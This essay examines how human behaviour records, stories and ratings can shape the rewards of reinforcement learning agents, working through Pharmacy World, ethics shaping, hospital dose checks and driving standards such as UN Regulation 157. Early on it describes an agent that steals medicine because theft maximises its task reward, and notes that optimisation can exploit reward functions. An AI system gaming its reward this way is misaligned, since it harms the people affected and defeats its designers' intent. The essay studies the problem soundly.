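# Using human behaviour data to shape the rewards of reinforcement learning agents in high-stakes settings

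## Background and the case for learning from ordinary behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Engineers use it to play games, control robots and fine-tune chatbots. The reward is a number that the designer assigns to outcomes, and it rarely captures everything the designer cares about. When an agent's decisions can hurt someone, as in medicine or driving, what the reward leaves out may matter more than what it includes. One proposed remedy is to infer the missing part from records of how people behave.

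### A reward for fetching medicine

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl built Pharmacy World, a small simulated grid where an agent has to bring home medicine. The grid has a house, a bank that holds money, a doctor's office and a clinic that hold prescriptions, and a pharmacy that holds a weak drug and a strong one. The agent can generally get an item either by dealing with the people on the premises or by stealing it. As a baseline, the researchers trained an agent whose only reward came when it returned home with either drug.

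The errand has all the parts of a reinforcement learning problem. A state is the information the agent needs to choose an action, which here includes where it is and whether it has money and a prescription. An action is one of the moves open to it, such as walking north or asking the teller for cash. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes the policy. The task reward is the score the designer writes for doing the job, before anyone adds anything from human data. Here it is a number for getting home with the medicine.

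Agents usually count late rewards for less than early ones. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the standard formula for the return, the total the agent tries to maximise from time $t$ onwards:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.9 and the robot gets 10 points for the medicine. If stealing gets the robot home in eight steps, the reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^7$, about 4.8, at the start. If queueing and paying takes fourteen steps, the same reward is worth $10 \times 0.9^{13}$, about 2.5. These numbers are invented, but stealing has the higher value for any $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. The agent therefore steals without any malfunction, because stealing is the best policy for its score, and nothing in that score refers to the pharmacist.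 A Georgia Tech press release about related research describes the same choice (rob the pharmacy, deal politely with the pharmacists, or wait in line) and also concludes that robbery is the fastest and cheapest option.

A designer who tries to prevent theft with penalties needs one for each kind of theft. In Pharmacy World, an agent penalised for stealing the drug can still steal the money from the bank, and if that is penalised too, it can steal the prescriptions. Lesser offences, such as pushing to the front of the queue, need penalties as well. Wu and Lin (2017), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, object that listing every ethical and unethical scenario would take a great deal of work, if it is possible at all, and that each entry would then need a sensible reward. They also object that the right judgement changes with the situation, so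 an entry that was correct when the designer wrote it may be wrong later. Their example of a supermarket shopping robot shows that the list must also include things the robot ought to do, such as helping an elderly customer, assisting a lost child or reporting a wet floor. The abstract of *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* makes the same point about human values in general, which programmers can hardly list in full. The agent will also optimise whatever reward the designer does write down, and Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) warn in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a robotics textbook, that reward functions are hard to design and that optimisation can exploit them in ways nobody wanted.

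Most people sent on the same errand would queue and pay without consulting any list. They also leave records of doing so.

### Copying people, explaining them, measuring the distance

The simplest way to use such records is to copy the behaviour they contain. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the person's action in each situation, much as an image classifier is trained to predict the label on a photograph. When the agent picks from a fixed list of actions, Santana writes the loss for one record as $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy $\pi$ gave to the action $a$ that the person took in state $s$. The loss is 0.22 if that probability was 0.8 and 4.61 if it was 0.01. Training lowers the average loss over all the records.

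If 95 of 100 people at the pharmacy counter waited their turn and five pushed in, the policy with the lowest loss waits with probability 0.95 and pushes in with probability 0.05. Cloning reproduces good and bad behaviour in the proportions observed, and its loss does not account for what people were trying to achieve. A cloned policy is an example of a human model, meaning any learned estimate of how likely people are to take each action in a situation.

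Boltzmann choice does bring in what people are after. It assumes that people tend to pick the better option but sometimes slip, and that costly slips are rarer than cheap ones:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ in state $s$, meaning the return the person can expect after taking it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) explains that the coefficient $\beta$ represents how rational the person is. At $\beta = 0$ the modelled person chooses completely at random, and as $\beta$ grows towards infinity they get closer to always picking the best option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes this range as one of the model's practical advantages.

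Suppose a customer values waiting at 2, asking to go ahead at 1 and pushing in at 0. With $\beta = 1$, the three exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the model predicts waiting 67% of the time, asking 24% and pushing in 9%. With $\beta = 3$, the probabilities are about 95%, 5% and 0.2%.

Researchers like the formula because they can also use it to infer values from behaviour. In the first case waiting is 7.39 times as common as pushing in, and the natural logarithm of 7.39 is 2, so an observer who sees only the frequencies can recover the gap of 2 between the two values. Strictly, the observer recovers $\beta$ times the gap, because a gap of 1 with $\beta = 2$ would produce the same frequencies. Inverse reinforcement learning often uses a model of this sort in reverse to find a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

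The model has limits that its users acknowledge. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that the model describes someone who fails to optimise the true reward and does not, by itself, describe someone who is still learning or exploring. A first-time visitor may stand in the wrong line because they don't yet know which line is right, but the model treats the mistake as a noisy choice among options whose value they know. Other accounts of noisy choice are also plausible. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions random-utility models, common in marketing research, which randomly vary the value of each option and then choose the option with the highest resulting value.

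A designer who has a human model also needs a measure of how far the agent has strayed from it. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same options:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \ln \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise. Suppose people queue with probability 0.99 and steal with probability 0.01, while the agent queues with probability 0.6 and steals with probability 0.4. The sum with the agent's distribution first is $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.01)$, which is $-0.30 + 1.48$, or about 1.18 nats. The sum with the human distribution first is $0.99 \ln(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 \ln(0.01/0.4)$, or only about 0.46 nats.

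The order of the two distributions matters because the divergence weights each action by its probability under the first. If the agent comes first, its frequent theft dominates the total. If the people come first, theft contributes little because they rarely steal, and most of the 0.46 comes from the agent queueing too seldom. Putting the agent first also makes the divergence infinite if the agent sometimes takes an action to which the human model assigns zero probability, which is one reason to be careful about probabilities of exactly zero.

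### Where the human data come from

The most direct source of data is people doing the task itself. For the errand, people would fetch medicine, perhaps by steering the robot with a joystick, so that each record pairs the robot's situation with an action it can perform. Such demonstrations teach the robot how to do the job and, at the same time, how to behave on the way. They are also expensive. Wu and Lin worry that a designer who pays for them will end up with data from only a handful of people, whose habits are then mistaken for everyone's, and that the demonstrators may not know the best way to do the job.

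Wu and Lin instead propose recording people who are doing something other than the agent's task. Footage of shoppers inside one supermarket may be hard to get, but data on people shopping or wandering in any commercial district are plentiful. A jogger goes around an injured cat in the road, just as someone on the way to the pharmacy should. Using such data relies on the premise, which Wu and Lin state openly, that most people behave ethically under normal circumstances. Because these records contain little or nothing about the task, Wu and Lin confine their method to ethical decisions that don't depend on the agent's goal. These include how to treat an injured stranger, but probably not how to handle somebody else's prescription.

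Crowds can also supply examples in writing. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) used crowdsourced narratives to train virtual agents, with rewards based on the events in the stories. Storytellers don't need to know the agent's environment or how to control the agent. But according to Harrison and colleagues, they skip steps they find obvious and mention events that match nothing the agent can do, so a person or program has to match the stories to the agent's actions. *Learning Norms from Stories* (2019) drew its dataset from *Goofus & Gallant*, a children's magazine feature that contrasts a badly behaved boy with a well-behaved one, so its examples are more or less labelled already.

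Human feedback can be as simple as a rating, a score or a choice between two behaviours. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) lists all three among the kinds of feedback from which researchers infer rewards. They are easier to collect than demonstrations. With chatbots, for example, people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025).

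Unlike the other two sources, written and labelled examples record what people describe or approve of, which may differ from what they do. For example, someone who writes a story about a customer waiting patiently in a queue may still push into one themselves.

### Something to seek, or something to stay near

A designer can use the collected data to create a shaping reward, which is added to the task reward to steer what the agent learns. The agent then maximises $R + H$, where $R$ is the task reward for getting the medicine and $H$ comes from the human data. In the errand, $H$ might add points for standing in the queue and subtract points for taking the medicine without paying.

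The data can also serve as a prior, a starting estimate of how to act that the agent should leave only for good reason. The designer trains a human model, usually freezes it, and subtracts from the agent's score a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the agent's policy and the model. A human model used this way is called an anchor policy. There is a closely related result in the theory of choice. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports earlier work showing that Boltzmann choice is the best policy for an agent that starts out indifferent between its actions and is penalised for moving away from indifference, with the penalty measured in relative entropy (another name for KL divergence). If a human model replaces indifference as the starting point, the agent begins with ordinary behaviour and departs from it only where the gain outweighs the penalty.

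The two uses give the agent different incentives. An agent rewarded for an act has a reason to repeat it. Harrison and colleagues had to guard against this, because people in stories go in and out of buildings, and an agent rewarded for entering might do so forever. A penalty for diverging from human behaviour doesn't create this incentive, because the best possible penalty is zero, and the agent gets it by behaving exactly as the human model predicts. But the penalty also applies when the agent behaves better than people do, such as when a robot stops for every lost child in a town where only one passer-by in three does.

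The distinction between changing the reward and changing the policy can be unclear, since a designer may calculate a shaping reward from a KL divergence, as Wu and Lin do. Researchers working on ethical behaviour change the reward much more often. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a systematic review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024), lists 22 papers that modify the reward function and eight that modify the policy, with three papers in both groups. The count includes papers that use hand-written rules as well as those that use human data, so it is better evidence of where researchers intervene than of which use of human data works better.

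### The argument in four assumptions

The case for the whole approach, whichever data and whichever use, can take the form of an argument with four premises.

1. Typical conduct is acceptable: what most of the recorded people do in a situation is in line with the norms of the group the agent is to serve. This is false wherever a bad habit is common, as when most drivers on a road exceed the limit.
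2. The data can be read correctly: the designer can work out from recorded actions, stories or labels what people were aiming at and what they were avoiding. This is false if the assumed model of choice misdescribes people, and *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) puts the consequence bluntly: a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't recover the right reward from behaviour alone.
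3. The data cover the situations that matter: there are enough records of the circumstances in which the agent could do serious harm. This is false if the agent can reach such a circumstance and the people recorded seldom or never did, which may happen through the agent's own small errors, since each one can carry it a little further from anything in the demonstrations.
4. The signal survives optimisation: an agent that trains hard against the human reward or the human model still ends up behaving acceptably. This is false if training turns up actions that score well on the learned signal and that the people behind the data would reject on sight.

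Conclusion: an agent trained on the task reward together with the human signal will do its job while respecting norms that nobody wrote down.

The argument needs all four premises, and each can fail separately because they concern different things: the people, the interpretation of their behaviour, the dataset and the training. For example, another thousand hours of footage from pharmacy counters might improve the dataset considerably, but it would not correct a bad habit that everyone in the footage shares.

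## Typical, plausible, acceptable and safe conduct

The assumption that typical conduct is acceptable holds at a pharmacy counter, where nearly everyone queues and thinks people should, but in other places people regularly do unlawful or dangerous things.

An action is typical in a situation if a large share of the people recorded in that situation took it. It is plausible if a model of human behaviour gives it a high probability, whether or not anyone should take it. It is acceptable if it follows the norms of a particular group, and safe if it keeps the probability of serious harm below a set limit over a set period, such as one action, one shift or one year. The last two terms mean little unless the writer specifies the group, limit and period.

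For any two of these properties, conduct can have one and lack the other. Driving slightly over the speed limit with the rest of the traffic is typical, but it is unlawful and so unacceptable to whoever set the limit. Braking as hard as the car allows is the safe response when a child runs into the road, but it makes up a tiny fraction of any driving record, and a model trained on few such moments may give it almost no probability.

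A sequence of actions can be plausible but unacceptable. Suppose someone steals a blank prescription form, copies a doctor's signature, waits until the pharmacy is busy and pays in cash. A model trained on accounts of how people carry out plans would assign each step a high probability given the one before, because the steps are in a sensible order. Harrison and Riedl's story-trained agents acted in a similar setting, a simulated bank robbery called Robbery World.

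Conduct that is plausible under a model may not even be typical of the people whose behaviour the model was fitted to. *A human factors approach to validating driver models for interaction-aware automated vehicles* (2021) fitted a published driver model to each of 3,279 human lane changes on busy highways. In the same conditions, the fitted model crashed or left the road in 41.7% of cases.

A custom can also be unsafe even when the people who practise it find it acceptable. For example, nurses on a hospital ward might stop checking each dose of medicine before giving it, because the checks almost never find an error and patients are waiting. Everyone on the ward might think this is sensible.

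### Small risks that add up

On the ward, common steps can also combine into an unsafe sequence. Suppose, using invented figures, that a pharmacist prepares one dose in 1,000 incorrectly. The pharmacist and the nurse each check every dose, each check misses one error in 100, and any error that reaches the patient does serious harm. With both checks, the risk of serious harm per dose is $0.001 \times 0.01 \times 0.01$, or one in ten million. If the nurse skips the check, the risk rises to one in 100,000.

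Now suppose the hospital's limit is one chance in 10,000 of serious harm per shift. A single skipped check uses up a tenth of that. But if each step carries an independent risk $p$, the chance of at least one harm in $n$ steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

For 30 doses with $p = 0.00001$, this comes to about three in 10,000, which is three times the limit. The thirtieth dose is no different from the first, and an observer who judged each dose separately would approve them all.

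Shortcuts can also be more dangerous in combination. On a busy day the pharmacist may skip a check, expecting the nurse to do one, while the nurse skips hers, assuming the pharmacist has already done one. Either shortcut alone leaves the risk of serious harm at one in 100,000 per dose. Together they raise it to one in 1,000, or about 3% over 30 doses. A human model that predicts each person's next action would rate both shortcuts as common, so an agent penalised only for unusual actions would receive no penalty for combining them.

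### Speeding and rolling stops

Speeding is the best-measured common violation. According to *Vehicle speed compliance statistics for Great Britain*, 43% of car drivers exceeded the limit on 30 mph roads in free-flowing traffic in 2024, as did 44% on motorways and 9% on single carriageways with the national speed limit. Road Safety GB's *Speed limit compliance increases in 2024* (2025) reports 2018 figures of 51% for 30 mph roads and 50% for motorways. The measuring sites have no junctions, hills, sharp bends or speed cameras, so the figures reflect the speeds drivers choose when little slows them down, not driving in general. They also don't separate cars barely over the limit from those far above it.

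Speeding may be typical enough for an agent to learn, depending on how the agent uses the data. On a 30 mph road, 57% of drivers kept to the limit, so a policy that always took the most common choice would do the same. A behaviour-cloned policy would reproduce the mixture and speed about 43% of the time. Speeding also varies with the time of day. Business Motoring's *Speeding down since 2018, finds DfT* notes that 70% of cars were over the limit on these roads at 5 a.m. Adding the time of day to the human model would make it more accurate, but even the policy that takes the most common choice would then speed at 5 a.m.

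Many drivers will recognise the rolling stop, the habit of slowing almost to a halt at a stop sign and then driving on. In October 2020 Tesla added it to Full Self-Driving Beta, driver-assistance software it was then testing with a limited group of customers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, describes the function. A car could pass through an all-way-stop intersection at up to 5.6 mph if the function was on, the car had detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was sufficient, and every road into the intersection had a limit of 30 mph or less. Otherwise it stopped completely. In January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, Tesla recalled 53,822 vehicles and said it would disable the function through a software update.

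Tesla programmed its cars to make rolling stops. The recall filing describes a function with its own setting, designed to work under listed conditions, so the recall is not evidence that a learned policy picked up a bad habit from recorded drivers. It does show that people can disagree about a habit even after someone has specified it carefully. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022). The filing says the function could increase collisions, but that Tesla knew of none. Fifteen months without a known collision would be reassuring if the cars had made millions of rolling stops, but much less so if they had made a few thousand, and the filing doesn't give the number. A broader recall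 in February 2023 covered all 362,758 vehicles with the software, which could behave unsafely around intersections and did not always follow speed limits (Fortune, 2023).

Even if a rolling stop were safe for an attentive person, it might not be safe for a self-driving car. The person has looked into the side road and perhaps heard a bicycle. The car rolls through when it has detected nobody, which protects a cyclist only if the detector works. The less reliably the car detects others compared with a person, the riskier the same manoeuvre is.

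The number of cars running the same software matters as well. If each rolling stop carried a one in ten million chance of a collision and a driver made ten a day, that driver's risk would be about 1 in 2,700 a year, which many people would ignore. If all 53,822 recalled cars did the same, they would make about 196 million rolling stops a year and cause about 20 collisions. The same number of human drivers with this habit would cause as many, but each driver chooses only their own behaviour, whereas a car company sets the behaviour of every car with one design decision. The cars also share faults, so if the software fails to recognise a cyclist towing a trailer, every car fails in the same way.

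### Ratings of recorded driving

Traffic laws can determine whether a car should have stopped, but rarely how much room it should leave a wobbling cyclist. Researchers can ask people to rate the options in such cases. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this for 4,021 driving segments from Waymo, the US company that runs driverless taxis. They chose difficult situations that occur in less than 0.03% of daily driving, such as debris in the road or pedestrians who behave unexpectedly.

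For a critical moment in each scene, a motion-prediction model generated possible paths for the next five seconds. Trained raters picked three, at least one of which had to be appropriate, and scored them from 0 to 10. Each path started at 10 and lost two points for each failure of safety, legality or reaction time, and one each for needless braking and inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when faults combined. The scale combines safety, acceptability and convenience in one number, so a path that broke one traffic law could get an 8, as could a legal path that braked needlessly and was inefficient.

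Xu and colleagues then use the rated paths to score any other path. If the new path lies close enough to a rated one, it gets the same rating $s$. Outside that zone the score falls off quickly:

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\,0)}$$

Here $d$ is the larger of the sideways and lengthwise ratios of distance from the rated path to permitted distance. At 11 metres per second or more, the permitted distances three seconds ahead are 1 metre sideways and 4 metres lengthwise. A path 1.2 metres to one side of a path rated 10 therefore scores $10 \times 0.1^{0.2}$, about 6.3. The calculation takes the best match among the three rated paths, averages the results at three and five seconds, and raises any score below 4 to 4.

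*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the path the recorded car took averages 8.13 on this score across the validation scenes. The recorded path therefore can't be treated as correct by definition, but the gap of almost two points from the ideal doesn't measure how far expert drivers fall short. The raters scored generated paths, so the recorded path can lose points just for lying outside the permitted distance of all three rated paths. Its score is also limited by the ratings available in each scene, and in some scenes the best path got only a 6. Waymo's logs also mix manual driving with driving by its own software, so the average doesn't describe human drivers alone.

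The same benchmark offers better evidence on whether staying close to recorded driving is a good target. Across 19 systems submitted to it, Xu and colleagues found only a mild relationship between closeness to the recorded path and the raters' score. WayNet was among the closest to the recorded paths but was rated much lower than most, while HMVLM was further away than many and was rated near the top.

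Rowe and colleagues first trained Poutine, a driving model, to predict recorded driving. After this training, it scored 8.12 on the validation scenes, almost the same as the recorded paths. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on fewer than 500 rated frames, with the raters' score as the reward, and its score on Waymo's separate hidden test rose from 7.91 to 7.99. The improvement is small, but it came from people's judgements of driving and needed no further recordings. High scores remain hard to get, as *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (2026) shows in its comparison of published results on the hidden test, where the ten best include methods that scored 7.84 and 7.86.

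### The careful driver of regulation

Regulators could have told manufacturers to match the typical driver. They have generally picked a better one.

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane without a human driving. It entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations treaty record. Some of its requirements are numerical. For example, in the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research service, a car travelling at 60 km/h must stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle in front. For conditions that the collision-avoidance rules do not specify, the benchmark is what a "competent and careful human driver" could do to minimise the risk.

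Applying such a benchmark requires estimating what this driver would have done. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) describes the regulation's method, which simulates a skilled and attentive driver in the same scenario to separate preventable from unpreventable collisions. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the automated car should have avoided it too. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) contrasts this method with outcome-based targets, such as an accident rate per hour or a lower overall risk than human driving.

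*Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) tests the regulation's two simulated drivers. The competent and careful driver model starts to perceive a car cutting in once that car has moved more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. It then takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and 0.75 seconds to start braking, and it brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The fuzzy safety model has no such fixed thresholds and brakes in proportion to the danger.

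Olleja and colleagues reconstructed 38 near-crashes from a large US study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving, and replaced the driver with each model in turn. The competent and careful model braked later than the driver in 27 events and crashed in three of them. It braked earlier in seven and did not react in the remaining four. The fuzzy safety model never crashed and braked earlier than the driver in 28 events, often so early that the researchers consider the model overly careful.

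The comparison favours the human drivers. A near-crash is by definition an event in which the driver avoided crashing, so they could not have had any crashes. Earlier filtering had also removed drivers who were distracted or who steered away instead of braking. The model's three crashes are therefore weak evidence that the competent and careful model is worse than people in general, but they cast doubt on whether it represents a competent and careful driver.

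A machine also doesn't need to have the model's reaction time. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.15 seconds to react travels about 35 metres before starting to brake, while a machine that takes 0.3 seconds travels 9 metres. The machine could therefore follow the car in front at a distance that would be reckless for a person. But a person driving behind the machine would still need 1.15 seconds to react when it braked.

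The UK has put its version of the benchmark into law. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* (2024) defines a vehicle as travelling "safely" if it meets an acceptably safe standard and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. These are separate tests, so a vehicle that harmlessly rolls through stop signs could pass the first and fail the second. The principles for judging safety must aim for vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Neither provision had come into force by mid-June 2026.

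That month the government published draft principles in a consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026), which explicitly sets the standard of a careful and competent driver above that of the average driver. It points out that the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or drunk, as well as people who have the skill but don't always take care. Under the draft, any data developers use from human drivers should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding. On a 30 mph road at 5 a.m., only about 30% of the measured drivers would count as law-abiding. A designer would have to discard most of the record, and would need the speed limit to know which part. In that case the norm comes from the law, and the data only show how people behave when they follow it.

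International rules have since moved the same way. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). According to UN News (2026), these systems must perform at least as well as a competent human driver.

### Whose norms

Someone still has to decide which drivers count as careful. According to *Automated vehicles*, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a definition based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners. In Britain, the Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, consulted on three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and a driver who is safer than average. All respondents wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise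 disagreed. When the government later proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

Driving data can't resolve such disagreements, partly because drivers are not the only people affected. A speeding driver evidently accepts the speed, but the records don't show whether the pedestrians on that street do. Patients on the ward bear the risk of the skipped checks and may not know about them. Under the draft UK principles, automated vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk for a particular group of road users. A car that perfectly matched the drivers it was trained on could still violate that principle.

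Norms also differ between places, though perhaps less than one might expect. Rowe and colleagues trained a version of Poutine only on driving recorded in Japan, where cars keep to the left, and tested it on Waymo's American scenes. It scored 7.74, compared with 8.12 for the version also trained on Waymo's data. Japanese driving apparently has much of what American raters want from a driver. But the score covers a five-second path, so it provides little evidence about customs that take longer to unfold.

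### Ordinary conduct against a bare task reward

A defender of human data can accept all of this and still argue that Wu and Lin's premise about most people is enough to improve on an agent that has no information about human behaviour. A car rewarded only for arriving early, like the agent that stole the medicine, has no incentive to obey the rules and would not even slow down at a stop sign. Ordinary drivers are far from perfect, but they stop at red lights and steer around people.

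Typical driving also has some safety value, because other people can anticipate it. The draft principles in *Automated vehicles* include predictable behaviour, and one respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that very cautious automated cars might provoke aggressive driving around them. Obeying the speed limit can conflict with being predictable when everyone else is speeding.

The defender's comparison is probably right, though the evidence for it comes from small simulations such as Pharmacy World rather than from roads. The comparison also uses a weak baseline, since no car company would deploy a system rewarded only for arriving early. The realistic baseline is a task reward plus the rules that people have already written down. Speed limits and minimum following distances are easy to specify, and it makes little sense to learn them from drivers who often ignore them.

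Machines may also be able to drive much more safely than a typical human. *Automated vehicles* cites research by Waymo in which its cars, over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The consultation says this suggests that current deployments outperform the average driver, but cautions that the result comes from a single operator driving outside the UK. If the result holds more widely, staying close to average human driving would eventually lead to avoidable deaths.

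Human data are most useful where no one has written a rule but most people behave well anyway, as when a jogger steps around an injured cat. It is less clear what a designer should do about the ward, where the custom is dangerous and there may be no written rule either.

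## Rewarding an agent for acting as most people do

If nearly every nurse on a ward skips the second check, an agent rewarded for acting like most people would learn to skip it too. Wu and Lin's method, ethics shaping, uses this kind of reward. The method is simple enough to work through by hand, and a worked example shows how much depends on the step from counting actions to judging them.

### From counts to a human policy

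The designer first counts how often people took each action in each state. Wu and Lin treat every record as a vote that the action was right, because people usually think their choice is better than the alternatives. Suppose nine customers each reach the pharmacy counter while someone else is waiting. Eight wait their turn, one asks to go ahead because her bus is about to leave, and nobody pushes in.

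Behaviour cloning would turn these counts into proportions of 89%, 11% and 0%. Wu and Lin instead use a formula from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), who designed it for a different kind of data. In their setting a person watches the agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". For each action $a$, $\Delta_a$ is the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones, and $C$ is the probability that a label is correct. If exactly one action in the state is right, the probability that it is $a$ is proportional to

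$$C^{\Delta_a}\,(1-C)^{\sum_{j \neq a} \Delta_j}$$

People going about their business leave no "wrong" labels. Wu and Lin approximate them by subtracting the mean count in each state, so that 8, 1 and 0 become 5, −2 and −3. The customer with the bus to catch now counts as if observers had called her request wrong twice more often than right. Because the centred counts add up to zero, the formula simplifies to

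$$\left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a}$$

Wu and Lin set $C$ to 0.95 in their experiments, which makes the base 0.95/0.05, or 19. Waiting gets a weight of $19^5$, about 2.5 million. Asking gets $19^{-2}$, about 0.003, and pushing in gets $19^{-3}$, about 0.0001. Dividing each weight by the total gives waiting a probability of almost exactly 1. Asking to go ahead, which one customer in nine did, has a probability of about one in 894 million, and pushing in has a probability of about one in 17 billion.

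The odds between two actions depend only on the difference between their counts, so subtracting the mean doesn't change the final probabilities. A lead of one record gives odds of 19 to 1, and a lead of two gives 361 to 1. If 500 people did one thing and 490 did another, the lead of ten gives odds of about six trillion to one, although the split is almost even. Collecting more data usually makes the human policy more extreme, because the gap between two counts tends to grow with the dataset even when the proportions stay the same.

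That makes sense for the problem Griffith and colleagues were solving. If a teacher knows the one right move and mislabels it 5% of the time, ten extra votes for a move are overwhelming evidence that it is right. The researchers adjusted their test games to fit this assumption by subtracting 10 points from all but one move wherever a state had several equally good ones. Customers at a counter, however, can act in more than one acceptable way, and their choices are not noisy attempts at a single correct answer.

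Griffith and colleagues also argued against turning human feedback into a reward. They instead multiplied the policy derived from the labels by the agent's own policy, which they called policy shaping. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) uses the same name for steering agents with classifiers. In small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher, Griffith and colleagues' method scored higher than reward shaping in seven of eight comparisons, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Wu and Lin kept the formula for the labels but returned to adding a reward.

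### A reward with three cases

The next step compares the human policy, $P_H$, with the agent's, $P_A$. The agent in Wu and Lin's experiments usually takes the action it currently values most and sometimes explores at random. For the comparison, they convert its values into probabilities using the Boltzmann formula. They then compute the KL divergence with the agent's distribution first:

$$D(s) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_A(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, P_H(\cdot \mid s)\big)$$

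The shaping reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D(s) & \text{if } P_A(a \mid s) > P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D(s) & \text{if } P_A(a \mid s) < P_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } P_H(a \mid s) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The first line penalises an action that people almost never take and the agent takes more often than they do. Wu and Lin's examples are cutting in line and hurting people. The second line rewards an action that people nearly always take and the agent takes less often than they do, such as stopping for someone badly injured. The threshold $\tau_n$ should be close to zero and $\tau_p$ should be high, but Wu and Lin don't give the values they used. The coefficients $c_n$ and $c_p$ set the strength of the penalty and the bonus.

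Suppose that early in training the agent waits with probability 0.5, asks with probability 0.3 and pushes in with probability 0.2. The three terms of the divergence are −0.35, 5.82 and 4.39, which add up to 9.86 nats. With both coefficients set to 1, the rewards are as follows.

| Action at the counter | Times recorded | Human policy | Agent's policy | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waits | 8 | almost 1 | 0.5 | +9.86 |
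| Asks to go ahead | 1 | 1 in 894 million | 0.3 | −9.86 |
| Pushes in | 0 | 1 in 17 billion | 0.2 | −9.86 |

The agent gets the same penalty for asking politely as for pushing in, because the divergence is a single number for the whole state. The thresholds decide only whether an action gets a penalty, a bonus or nothing. They don't make the penalty larger for a serious offence than for an unusual request.

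With $C$ at 0.95, the third case, in which the agent receives no shaping reward, covers very few of the actions on which people are divided. If five people did one thing and three did another, the less common action gets a probability of 0.28%, which is below a threshold of 1%. The third case applies mainly when counts are tied or one apart, or when nobody was recorded in the state.

The shaping reward also changes as the agent learns. If the agent now waits with probability 0.99 and gives each of the other two actions 0.005, the divergence drops to 0.16 nats, and the penalty for pushing in falls from 9.86 to 0.16. If pushing in saves time worth one point of task reward, it is now better than waiting by 0.68 points, after subtracting both the penalty and the 0.16 bonus for waiting. As the agent learns this, it becomes more likely to push in, the divergence rises and the penalty returns. The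 agent might settle at some intermediate rate of pushing in or swing back and forth. Larger coefficients would make this happen less often, but a fixed penalty for pushing in would not fade at all.

One advantage of the fading is that it weakens the agent's incentive to repeat a rewarded act endlessly, because the bonus for a common action shrinks as the agent learns to choose it as reliably as people do.

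### Rare actions and wrong actions

Ethics shaping treats rare actions as wrong. But an action may be rare because people disapprove of it, because few people need it, because it takes skill, or because most people can't be bothered. A pharmacist who phones the doctor about an odd prescription is doing something unusual and right. If eight nurses out of nine skip the second check, the human policy assigns the ninth nurse's conduct a probability of one in 894 million, as it did for the customer with the bus to catch, and the agent earns a bonus for skipping the check.

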